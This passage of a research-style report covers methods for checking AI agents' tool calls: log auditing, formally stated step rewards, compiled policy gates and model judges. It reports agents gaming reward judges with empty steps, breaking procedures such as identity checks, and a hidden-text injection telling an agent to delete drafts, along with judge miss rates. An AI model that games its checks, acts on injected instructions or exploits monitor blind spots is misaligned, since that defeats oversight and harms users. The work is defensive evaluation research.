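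OpenRouter shows another run of this request that also scored 1, in which GPT-5.1 confirmed the payment method and the changes before making them.

### Finding broken rules in a log

The checks above were written for this one study. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present a tool, AgentPex, that works out what to check from the agent's own instructions. It works in three steps:

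1. It converts a log into a standard form with the system prompt, the tool schemas and all the messages.
2. A language model extracts explicit rules from the prompt and schemas. It also predicts which calls the task needs and how it should end.
3. Model judges compare the log with each group of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score in the most important groups.

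In one airline run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent did so, and τ²-bench gave it full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85. The agent lost points for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the policy forbids, and for commenting that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective remarks. It also lost points for not re-checking the reservations after cancelling them, a step required by AgentPex's predicted plan but not by the airline's policy.

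Sharma and colleagues applied the tool to 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. This figure overstates the problem, because 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs were messages that combined text with a tool call. More seriously, o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check in seven instances, which neither of the other models did.

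The evidence for the tool's accuracy is thin. People checked 13 violations that it had flagged in the telephone-support domain and found no false alarms. They also checked ten extracted rules against the prompts and found nine fully correct and one missing a condition. Only two of the runs they examined had been judged compliant, so these checks provide little evidence of how often the tool misses violations.

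Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a low score for following the rules on responses predicts that the task failed. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is a weak predictor of failure, but even a perfect detector of broken procedure could predict failure this poorly if agents often broke rules in successful runs. The tool costs about two cents per run, so a company could afford to use it on most of its conversations. Someone would still have to sort the serious violations from the trivial ones.

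### Whether a harmless violation matters

In one run, an agent skipped the required calculator and wrote "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. One could argue that procedure matters only when it changes the outcome, and Sharma and colleagues accept that skipping the calculator can look like a feature, since the agent saves time and gets the right answer. They suggest that developers separate the rules an agent must obey from those that are only advice.

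Written rules can also be wrong or unclear. The airline policy requires the agent to deny requests that break the policy and to transfer customers to a human only if it can't handle their request. A customer who keeps demanding a forbidden cancellation could plausibly fall under either rule, but Cao and colleagues count unnecessary transfers as violations.

Some expected outcomes are also wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. According to its companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some expected solutions cancel flights that the policy does not allow to be cancelled, so an agent that follows the policy scores 0 on those tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes corrections to the older tasks, many of them prompted by an audit by Amazon.

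Cao and colleagues found a similar fault in a task about a family emergency. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book it, and the run scored 1. If the booking had gone through, the score would have been 0, because the expected solution included no new booking.

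These faults are a reason to correct the policies and tests, but procedure still matters. An identity check changes nothing when the caller is genuine, and τ-bench gives its simulated customers the identities of account holders, so an agent that never checked would lose few or no points. If one real caller in a thousand were an impostor, the same agent would reach the right result 999 times and hand over someone's account once. A test of ordinary outcomes is unlikely to include the impostor's call.

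Final-state scoring may also greatly understate how much the shop's policy helps, because it largely ignores whether the agent checked identities or waited for a "yes". Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its success rate by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, compared with 22.4 points on the airline tasks, but the small drop on the shop tasks is weak evidence for the outcome view given this limitation.

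Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. Rossi had instructions to get the upgrade, so the test's expected final database was the same whatever he believed about the price. A real customer might have kept the cheaper ticket if the agent had quoted $209. In that case the false quote would have changed the outcome, because the right final state depends on what the customer would have chosen with accurate information.

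### Which rules a program can check

Some rules in the two policies concern only the order or number of calls. Others depend on what the tools returned or on what the agent and customer said to each other.

| Rule | Calls | Tool results | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the items in an order only once | needed | | |
| Identify the customer before changing an order | needed | | |
| Cancel a shop order only while it is pending | needed | needed | |
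| Charge only a payment method in the customer's profile | needed | needed | |
| Use insurance to cancel a flight only for health or weather reasons | needed | needed | needed |
| List the details and get a "yes" before changing the database | needed | | needed |
| State nothing that the customer or the tools did not provide | | needed | needed |

A short predicate can enforce the second rule in its simplest form:

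```python
def identified_first(calls):
    for call in calls:
        if call.name in {"find_user_id_by_email", "find_user_id_by_name_zip"}:
            return True
        if call.name in ORDER_CHANGES:
            return False
    return True
```

This would catch an agent that issued a refund without looking up the customer, but not one that made up an email address and happened to find an account. Weak models do invent such values. In one of OpenRouter's examples, Llama 3.1 8B first tried to change a reservation whose number the customer had never given, for a passenger called "John Doe". A stricter predicate could require the address to appear in one of the customer's messages. Even then, anyone who knew a customer's name and postcode could pass, because the shop's policy accepts those as proof of identity.

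When a rule depends only on calls and stored data, the company can build it into the tool. The shop's software already rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The airline's software doesn't check whether a flight may be cancelled, so the policy requires the agent to check. A policy gate could apply such rules before each call runs. A developer could also use the rules to reward individual steps in training.

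Rules about the conversation are harder to check because they depend on meaning. A program can search for the word "yes", but customers also write "go ahead", and a "yes" may answer a different question. A model judge can handle this variety, but it can make mistakes like the one about travel insurance.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by turning part of the conversation into a tool-call argument. If `update_reservation_flights` had required a `max_charge` field and the agent had entered the $69 that Rossi accepted, the airline's software could have rejected the $209 charge without reading the conversation. The agent could still enter a higher figure than the customer had agreed to, but a program could then compare that figure with the amount in the agent's last message.

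## Lean4AgenticRL: rewarding steps by formally stated conditions

An outcome reward gives every step in a run the same credit or blame, even when a successful run includes pointless steps or a failed run includes good ones. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tried to score the steps separately by stating in a formal language what each part of a task must achieve. Their agents repair software and solve other problems at the command line, so most of the agents' tool calls contain code, which a tool schema hardly constrains.

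### From a plan to scored steps

The formal language is Lean 4, in which people write both programs and mathematical proofs. A small trusted program checks each proof mechanically. One training attempt goes as follows:

1. **Plan:** the agent explores the task's files and writes a plan in English, based on a general template. For software repair, the template is to explore the code, reproduce the fault, fix it, verify the fix and submit it.
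2. **Execute:** the same agent carries out the plan through tool calls.
3. **Translate:** a larger model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3, turns the plan into Lean code. Each stage gets a precondition, which must hold when the agent enters it, and a postcondition, which must hold when the agent leaves.
4. **Divide:** a model reads the recorded steps in order and decides whether each one continues the current stage, starts the next or returns to an earlier one.
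5. **Score:** programs and model judges check the conditions and the individual calls.

For the hotel agent, the precondition for cancelling the Lisbon booking might be that the customer has confirmed its number. The postcondition could look like this:

```lean
structure Bookings where
  status : String → String

def lisbonCancelled (after : Bookings) : Prop :=
  after.status "B-1042" = "cancelled"
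```

The first definition treats the database as a function from booking numbers to statuses. The second is a true-or-false statement about the database after the stage.

Conditions like this combine simpler predicates. A program can decide some of them, such as whether the agent wrote certain content to a file. A model judge decides others, such as whether a code change addresses the cause of the fault.

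### How the three rewards combine

The outcome reward α is 1 if the task's tests pass and −1 if they don't. The stage reward β is 1 if the stage's postcondition held at the end and −1 if it didn't. The call reward γ is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 for any other step. For a step that breaks no rule, the combined reward is

$$r = \alpha + w\beta, \qquad w = 0.5 \text{ if } \alpha = 1, \quad w = 0.2 \text{ if } \alpha = -1$$

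If the step does break a rule, its reward becomes the lower of $r$ and −1.

| Outcome of the run | Stage's postcondition | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | held | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 |
| Success | did not hold | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | held | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure | did not hold | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a failed run always scores lower than an ordinary step in a successful run, however well the stage went. The penalty has no effect in the bottom row because the reward is already below −1.

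These scores apply only when no attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. The main training runs used 32 attempts per task, so the scores applied when there were no successes or at least 24. With 1 to 23 successes, every step gets only α, and even a call that would otherwise be penalised gets 1 if its run succeeds.

Wang and colleagues use the scores only in groups whose outcomes hardly differ, because GRPO would otherwise learn little from those groups. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show how serious this lack of signal can be. They trained a small model to explain why a policy gate had allowed or blocked an action. When they rewarded only the correct decision, the model soon got every decision right, and in 137 of the 150 training steps it learned nothing about giving the right reasons.

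Wang and colleagues also changed GRPO to compare steps from the same stage of the general template across attempts, rather than whole attempts. Suppose every repair attempt fails, but half of the steps in the "fix" stage come from attempts whose fix met its postcondition. Those steps get a reward of −0.8, and the others get −1.2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the GRPO scores are +1 and −1. With the outcome reward alone, all the scores would be zero.

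Wang and colleagues kept the weight of β small so that agents would gain little by gaming it. But when all outcomes in a group are the same, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. With a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the scores in this example would still be +1 and −1. The small weight therefore limits the gain from gaming β only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

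### Penalties for empty steps

Because model judges decide part of β, an agent can learn to impress the judge without making progress. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, for example, the agent can simply run the same test several times. The six rules behind γ penalise a step that:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- does nothing or only waits
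- prints fixed text from the command line
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- contains no tool call, unless it is the final step
- reruns a command within a stage when no call has changed anything in between

A program can apply these rules without a judge. It parses each command into a syntax tree, much as the Berkeley scorer does with a tool call, and tests the result.

Wang and colleagues made γ only a penalty, so that an agent could avoid losing reward by following the rules but could not gain any from γ itself. If every acceptable call earned a reward, an agent could collect more by making many acceptable but useless calls, much as the chemistry agent did.

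The rules can still misclassify a step. An agent that waits 30 seconds for a server to start appears to break the second rule, although waiting may be correct. An agent that opens a different irrelevant file at each step breaks none of the rules.

Wang and colleagues tested γ by training the 9-billion-parameter model on software repair for 30 steps with and without it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the model solved 56.0% with γ and 49.4% without it. The model trained without γ repeated commands 67% more often than before training, while the one trained with γ almost never repeated them.

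### How much of the gain comes from the formal rewards

The full training produced LAR-9B from Qwen-3.5-9B and LAR-27B from Qwen-3.8-27B. The training tasks were command-line problems from TMax and software repairs from SWE-ReBench. TerminalBench, the other benchmark, has 89 command-line tasks and uses tests to check the final state of the computer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, as measured by Wang and colleagues.

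| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | TerminalBench-2.0 | TerminalBench-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 44.0 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| TMax-9B | 53.5 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| LAR-9B | 64.2 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 83.0 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| LAR-27B | 84.2 | 68.2 | 77.3 |

LAR-27B scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, the best result among the models of similar size in the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard of 1 October with 87.6%. The two TerminalBench columns are not directly comparable, because version 2.1 fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The newer Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves much more room for improvement, since the best models solved about 34% of its tasks at its release.

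In the experiments, the formal rewards accounted for only part of these gains. In the 30-step test, the score rose by about 12 points from the base model's 44.0%, and 6.6 of those points disappeared without γ. The remaining 5.4 came from the outcome reward, the stage reward and the comparison by stage together. No experiment removed β alone, or replaced the Lean conditions with a model judge that read the English plan. Since γ mainly protects β from gaming, it might add less in a system without β.

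Before any training, having Qwen-3.5-9B write and follow a plan raised its SWE-Bench Verified score only slightly, from 42.4% to 44.0%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the whole system with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only outcomes. On software repair, GRPO improved for 15 steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 20, while their system improved throughout the 30 steps. This is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show which component was responsible.

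Outcome rewards can also do better than this comparison suggests. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained TMax-9B from the same Qwen model with outcome rewards only and reports 33% on TerminalBench-2.0 and 29.6% on 2.1, almost the same as LAR-9B. But those tests used different software between the model and the computer, and the base model also scored higher with that software. When both models were tested with the same software, LAR-9B led by 5.6 and 1.9 points. Its larger lead in software repair may come partly from the SWE-ReBench tasks, which TMax-9B did not train on.

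### What Lean proves and what models decide

The conditions and the methods for checking them come from an earlier system for agents with fixed workflows, described in *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That system can prove that a workflow is consistent, meaning that earlier stages supply everything each stage's precondition requires. The proof relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that whenever a stage's precondition holds, the model can carry out the stage so that its postcondition holds too. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the agent will do what the workflow requires.

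Such a proof can still be useful. In one workflow, the stage that verified a repair needed details from the stage that made it, but had no access to the earlier conversation. Lean4Agent found this problem before any agent ran the workflow. After the developers fixed it, GPT-5.2's score on 50 hard software problems rose from 52% to 62%.

In Lean4AgenticRL, the proof seems to matter less. The translating model is instructed to repair only code that doesn't compile, and to keep a plan that fails the consistency check. The stage reward depends on whether the postcondition held in the recorded run. For this reward, Lean mainly combines the results of individual predicates, which an ordinary program could also do. Wang and colleagues chose Lean because it can express nested data and prove properties of loops, but they did not test whether a simpler language would train the agent as well.

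In an appendix, Lean4AgenticRL places the formal boundary after three tasks that models perform: translating the plan, dividing the run into stages, and judging the predicates that no program can decide. The table applies this boundary to some examples.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Each stage's precondition follows from earlier postconditions | A Lean proof that assumes LLMExec |
| The agent ran the same command three times in a row | A program that reads the recorded run |
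| The agent wrote the specified content to a file | A program that reads the recorded run |
| This step belongs to the "fix" stage | A model's decision |
| The change addresses the cause of the fault | A model judge that reads the recorded run |
| The conditions capture what the user wanted | No direct check |

A program or judge that reads a recorded run can establish only what happened in that run. The agent may behave differently the next time it attempts the same task.

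In Lean4Agent, programs could decide 1,302 of the 1,460 predicates in 12 workflows, and model judges handled the other 158. These counts may overstate how much programs can decide, because the judged predicates include important ones, such as whether the evidence shows that a repair is complete.

To measure errors, Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 training runs. It found faults in 8.0% of the predicate annotations, 6.2% of the stage divisions and 4.8% of the stage rewards. A check of 180 of its verdicts found one mistake. However, the review compared the conditions with the agent's plan, so a faithful translation of a bad plan would pass.

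### A castling rule missing from the plan

One TerminalBench task shows how a bad plan can pass. The agent must write a list of search-and-replace rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position for White. Wang and colleagues scored one attempt by the 27-billion-parameter model before training and one at each of three points during training.

| Training step | Task tests passed | Stages with β = 1 |
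|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| 40 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 80 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 120 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

The outcome reward was −1 for each of the first three attempts, even though the later ones were better. The stage reward reflected the improvement, which is the main argument for using it. However, part of the rise in the share of passed stages may be due to the shorter plans.

At step 80, two of the task's four tests failed. Both involved castling, a joint move of king and rook that the rules of chess forbid while the king is in check. The agent's plan required only that the squares between the two pieces be empty and that the player still have the right to castle. The agent's rules allowed castling out of check, but the stage that included them still got β = 1. The final verification stage also got β = 1, despite the failed tests.

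A different fault appeared at step 40. One stage was supposed to remove moves that left the king in check, but its rules missed checks by knights and pawns. All three judges passed it, citing a test position that contained no such check. The requirement was reasonable but the evidence was insufficient, whereas at step 80 the requirement was incomplete. Better judges could correct the step 40 fault, but to correct the step 80 fault they would have to compare the plan with the task.

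Conditions that are too weak are probably more dangerous in training than a few random errors. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute every correct reason for each decision, so they could compare any reward with the truth. One reward checked only whether a model's cited reasons were sufficient for the decision. The model learned to add needless reasons, and the reward reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In the same experiments, rewards from a model judge did not cause this decline because the judge still ranked better explanations higher. In Lean4Agent, people found 36 faulty predicates, all too permissive or too weak.

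### Who checks the conditions

A condition can be too weak even when it looks complete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

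The hotel condition above has a similar gap. It holds if the agent cancels Lisbon and then Porto as well. A better version also requires every other booking to stay the same:

```lean
def onlyLisbonCancelled (before after : Bookings) : Prop :=
  after.status "B-1042" = "cancelled" ∧
  ∀ b, b ≠ "B-1042" → after.status b = before.status b
```

The second part requires every booking `b` other than B-1042 to have the same status before and after. This closes the gap, but neither version helps if the customer meant Porto, because Lean would also accept a condition about B-1043.

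The translating model reads the agent's plan along with the task, so it might well write that condition if the plan named the wrong booking. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They asked three models, including GPT-5.5, to write a specification for each of 903 faulty C programs, given the program and the requirements it should have met. A specification faithful to those requirements would have exposed the fault.

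Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that passed as faithful. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification. In 111 of these, the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. The models worked without extended reasoning, so current systems may do better.

One possible remedy is to write the conditions from the request before the model sees any plan or code. Wang, Chen and colleagues had models reason about the requirement first, but this alone raised successes on faulty programs only from 676 to 680. Letting the models also revise their specifications with feedback from the verifier and a judge raised the number to 799, still less than 30% of the attempts.

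Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately confirm a specification, so software should make confirming it easy. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. A hotel agent could similarly ask a customer, "Should your Porto booking stay as it is?", which the customer can answer without reading Lean.

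In training there is usually no user to ask, so the task's tests stand in for what a user would want. These tests can also be too weak. Ivison and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the TMax tasks and their tests, then had GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. It judged 76.4% of the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Training on the repaired tasks raised their model's score on an easier version of Terminal-Bench from 59.8% to 65.6%, without any stage rewards. LAR-9B and LAR-27B were trained on TMax-15k, a version that may predate the repairs. If so, their outcome reward sometimes counted wrong solutions as successes, and a step towards one could earn the full 1.5.

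## Checking each call before it runs: compiled rules and a model judge

Better training makes bad calls rarer but doesn't rule them out, so developers also use policy gates to check calls before they run. NOMOS, a 2026 system, converts a written policy into fixed rules that a program applies. Google's semantic governance policies, also from 2026, use a language model to judge each call against plain-language rules and the user's request.

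### From a policy sentence to a rule

The shop policy in τ²-bench requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turn sentences like this into rules in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to block. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
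3. A program checks each proposed rule against the tool schemas, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. The program keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced and stores each with the policy sentence it came from.

In shortened form, the finished authentication rule looks like this:

```json
{ "type": "FORBIDDEN",
  "predicate": "user_not_authenticated",
  "tools": ["cancel_pending_order", "get_order_details", "modify_user_address"],
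  "clause": "At the beginning of the conversation, you have to authenticate the user identity" }
```

People write the conditions in advance, along with the code that evaluates them. The model only connects policy sentences to conditions and tools.

During a conversation, the gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's own statements, so an agent can't satisfy a confirmation rule by writing that the customer agreed. Each "yes" covers one attempted change, so the agent must ask again before another attempt, even if the first one failed. The gate takes about three microseconds to decide whether to allow a call. If it blocks the call, it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can try something else.

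A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. The two give different results when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record of whether the customer has confirmed a change, a prohibition on unconfirmed changes lets the call through, while a precondition requiring confirmation blocks it. The compiler therefore uses preconditions by default for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

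### What the verification guarantees

For the authentication sentence, the model first proposed blocking every tool until the customer had authenticated. That included the two look-up tools that authenticate customers, so no customer could have authenticated. The program, which checks for five such defects, found this one and removed the two tools from the rule.

| Defect | Example | What the program does |
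|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication, as above | Removes those tools from the rule |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | A customer must say "yes" before the agent checks a flight's status | Limits the rule to tools that change data |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | An insurance rule applied to the tool that changes flights | Removes that tool from the rule |
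| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | An authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools without good reason | A rule about compensation that would also cover new bookings | Rejects the rule |

The program repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate test with all checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

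A rule that passes is guaranteed only to be free of these particular defects, and it can still conflict with other rules. Suppose one rule blocks authentication until the agent has looked up the order, and another blocks the order look-up until the customer has authenticated. Each rule is acceptable alone, but together they stop every conversation. Yu and colleagues confirmed that a pair of rules with this kind of conflict loads without warning.

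The checks also don't establish that a rule means the same as the policy. The compiler turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks every use of the flight-change tool on basic economy tickets. But the airline's policy lets these customers change cabin, which is done with the same tool. In a sample of blocked calls, four were legitimate cabin upgrades. The rule would also have blocked Omar Rossi's upgrade, even if the agent had quoted him the correct price.

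The compiler can also miss a rule. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar system and notes that determinism does not guarantee correctness.

Yu and colleagues replay old conversations through new rules before putting the rules into use, which catches some errors of meaning. In a telephone-company test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler reversed this, producing a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every check on its structure, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. A rule that blocks most of the calls in successful conversations is probably wrong. Replay can't find a rule that is too weak, because such a rule blocks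 too little.

### Airline and shop results

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since the gate would always score well on its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes attempted without being blocked | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
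| Share of these that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Average success (pass^1) | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success on every attempt (five for the airline, four for the shop) | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

For the airline, the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1 rose from 0.51 to 0.67, so the agent became more consistent as well as more successful. The gains in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 were statistically significant, but those in pass^1 and pass^5 could be due to chance. None of the differences in the shop's success rates was significant.

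The two domains differ because the benchmark scores the state of the database. Many airline violations, such as cancelling a flight that the customer may not cancel, leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task, so blocking them gives the agent another chance. In the shop, the agent often broke a rule and still reached the right state, for example by making two changes on one "yes". Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful runs contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it.

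The number of violations depends partly on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate for the airline was 36.8% without the gate, and the gate hardly changed the share of shop runs that succeeded without a violation.

Part of the airline gain also comes from tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate raised the success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%. Only 28 database changes got through in the 250 runs, so at least 89 of the 117 successful runs changed nothing. The gate prevented a lot of harm in these runs, but the results don't show that it helps an agent complete the changes customers are entitled to.

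### Why the same approach cost 5 points or 76

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote one for each of its four settings. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its tasks when there was no attack.

| Setting | Attacks, no gate | Attacks, gate | Legitimate tasks, no gate | Legitimate tasks, gate |
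|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but the agent lost most of its ability to do legitimate work in Slack. The main rule in all four settings is that the user must have named the recipient, channel, web address or file that an action targets. In banking, a recipient in the account's payment history is also acceptable.

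This rule rarely blocks legitimate calls when users name their targets, as they usually do when they book a hotel or pay someone. A Slack user is more likely to ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent must then open a link that it found while reading, and an attacker's link would reach it the same way. The rule can't distinguish the two links, so it blocks both. The same problem occurs in banking, but to a lesser extent. When one user asked the agent to pay a bill, the gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

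Yu and colleagues conclude that no adjustment within this rule would stop it from blocking some legitimate calls. A company could accept targets from another trusted source, such as its staff directory, but the researchers didn't test this. Few legitimate calls were blocked in travel, but this is slightly misleading because one of the compiled rules there was weaker than the policy and let through both legitimate calendar entries and an unwanted one.

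The zeros in the attack column are weaker evidence than the airline and shop results because Yu and colleagues knew the attacks when they wrote the policies. As in the GAP tests, the gate did little to reduce attempts. In banking, the agent attempted the attacker's payment or password change in 42% of cases with the gate and 49% without it.

### Google's judge and the finance agent

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, use a language model as the gate. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts each model response that proposes a tool call. It sends the judge the proposed call, the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge then makes two checks:

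- **Intent:** does the call match what the user asked for?
- **Constraints:** does the call comply with the company's rules?

A call must pass both checks. If it fails either one, it does not run, and the agent receives a denial message. The company writes its rules in ordinary English, and the judge reads them without translating them into a formal language. The intent check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules.

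Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company has one rule: before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to @example.com addresses. The judge receives three calls:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
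|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Allowed | Passes both checks |
| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Denied | Breaks the rule about results |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Denied | The user didn't ask for it |

A program could check the address in the second email exactly, but it could not reliably recognise quarterly results that the agent had paraphrased. To be safe, it would have to block all outside email, including harmless messages. A NOMOS rule about targets could give the same answer as the judge on the deletion, because the user never named the drafts. But if the user had asked the agent to carry out the legitimate steps in a planning document, that rule would block those steps too, while a judge could take the request into account.

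Google gives several warnings. Verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, so Google recommends a dry run first, in which the system logs verdicts without blocking anything. The judge does not check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece, so developers must turn streaming off. The judge's only inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. If none of these gives the date of the earnings release, the judge can't determine whether the results are still secret.

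In another of Google's examples, a marketing agent may not start a campaign without a manager's approval. The judge denies the call at first but allows it after the user writes that a named manager has approved the budget. The judge has established that the conversation mentions an approval, which is weaker evidence than a record from the manager. If the approval matters, the company needs software that looks up that record.

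### How often model judges are wrong

Google's documentation gives no error rates, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports them for a similar judge in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The judge is a model that reviews risky calls in place of the user. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

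With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Even blocking just 0.4% of harmless calls can make most blocks mistaken when dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 calls the judge would stop about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. This is tolerable if a blocked agent can find another way, as Claude usually does.

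In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. It later gave the judge more information about the files and systems it protects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

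Fixed rules and models also make different mistakes. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked tool-call arguments in a simulated environment. Rules based on the schema caught every error of form, such as a missing argument. Three models looked for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool needed the stock symbol AAPL, and caught 63% to 71% of them. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones, so current models may well do better.

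Yu and colleagues made the closest comparison between a model judge and compiled rules. Their judge read the whole airline conversation before each database change. It scored 47.2% on pass^1, compared with 47.6% for the compiled rules, and 38.0% on pass^5, compared with 32.0%. Neither difference was significant. The judge increased the average time per conversation by 74%. When they replaced its model with one they ran on their own computers, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, so the result depends heavily on the judge's model.

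They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 database changes that their hand-written rules had already classified. The model's verdicts differed from the rules' on 77. In 30 of these, the log showed that the model was wrong. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. In 3 cases, the rules had missed a violation. Most of the other disagreements were about how to read the policy, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. They deliberately included many violations in the sample, so these counts don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic.

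Whether a judge's verdict counts as an error can depend on the standard used to check it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) includes a τ-bench conversation in which the agent made all three database changes correctly, but GPT-6 Sol judged it a failure. The agent had written to the customer in the same turn as a tool call, which the policy forbids, so the verdict was right under the policy but wrong when checked only against the final database.

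Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts from their own judge of customer-service agents and confirmed 89.3% of them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so in general they don't carry over from one agent to another. A hotel company therefore can't adopt Cao's figure or Anthropic's. It would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on its own agent and repeat this after replacing the agent's model.

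### One cancellation through both gates

Suppose the hotel site adopts four rules for its agent:

- Always notify the customer of a cancellation.
- Cancel only the customer's own bookings.
- Get a "yes" before cancelling.
- Cancel only the booking that the customer agreed to.

A gate like NOMOS could enforce three of them:

```python
def check(call, facts):
    if call.arguments["notify"] == "none":
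        return "BLOCK: always notify the customer"
    if facts.owner.get(call.arguments["booking_id"]) != facts.customer:
        return "BLOCK: not known to be this customer's booking"
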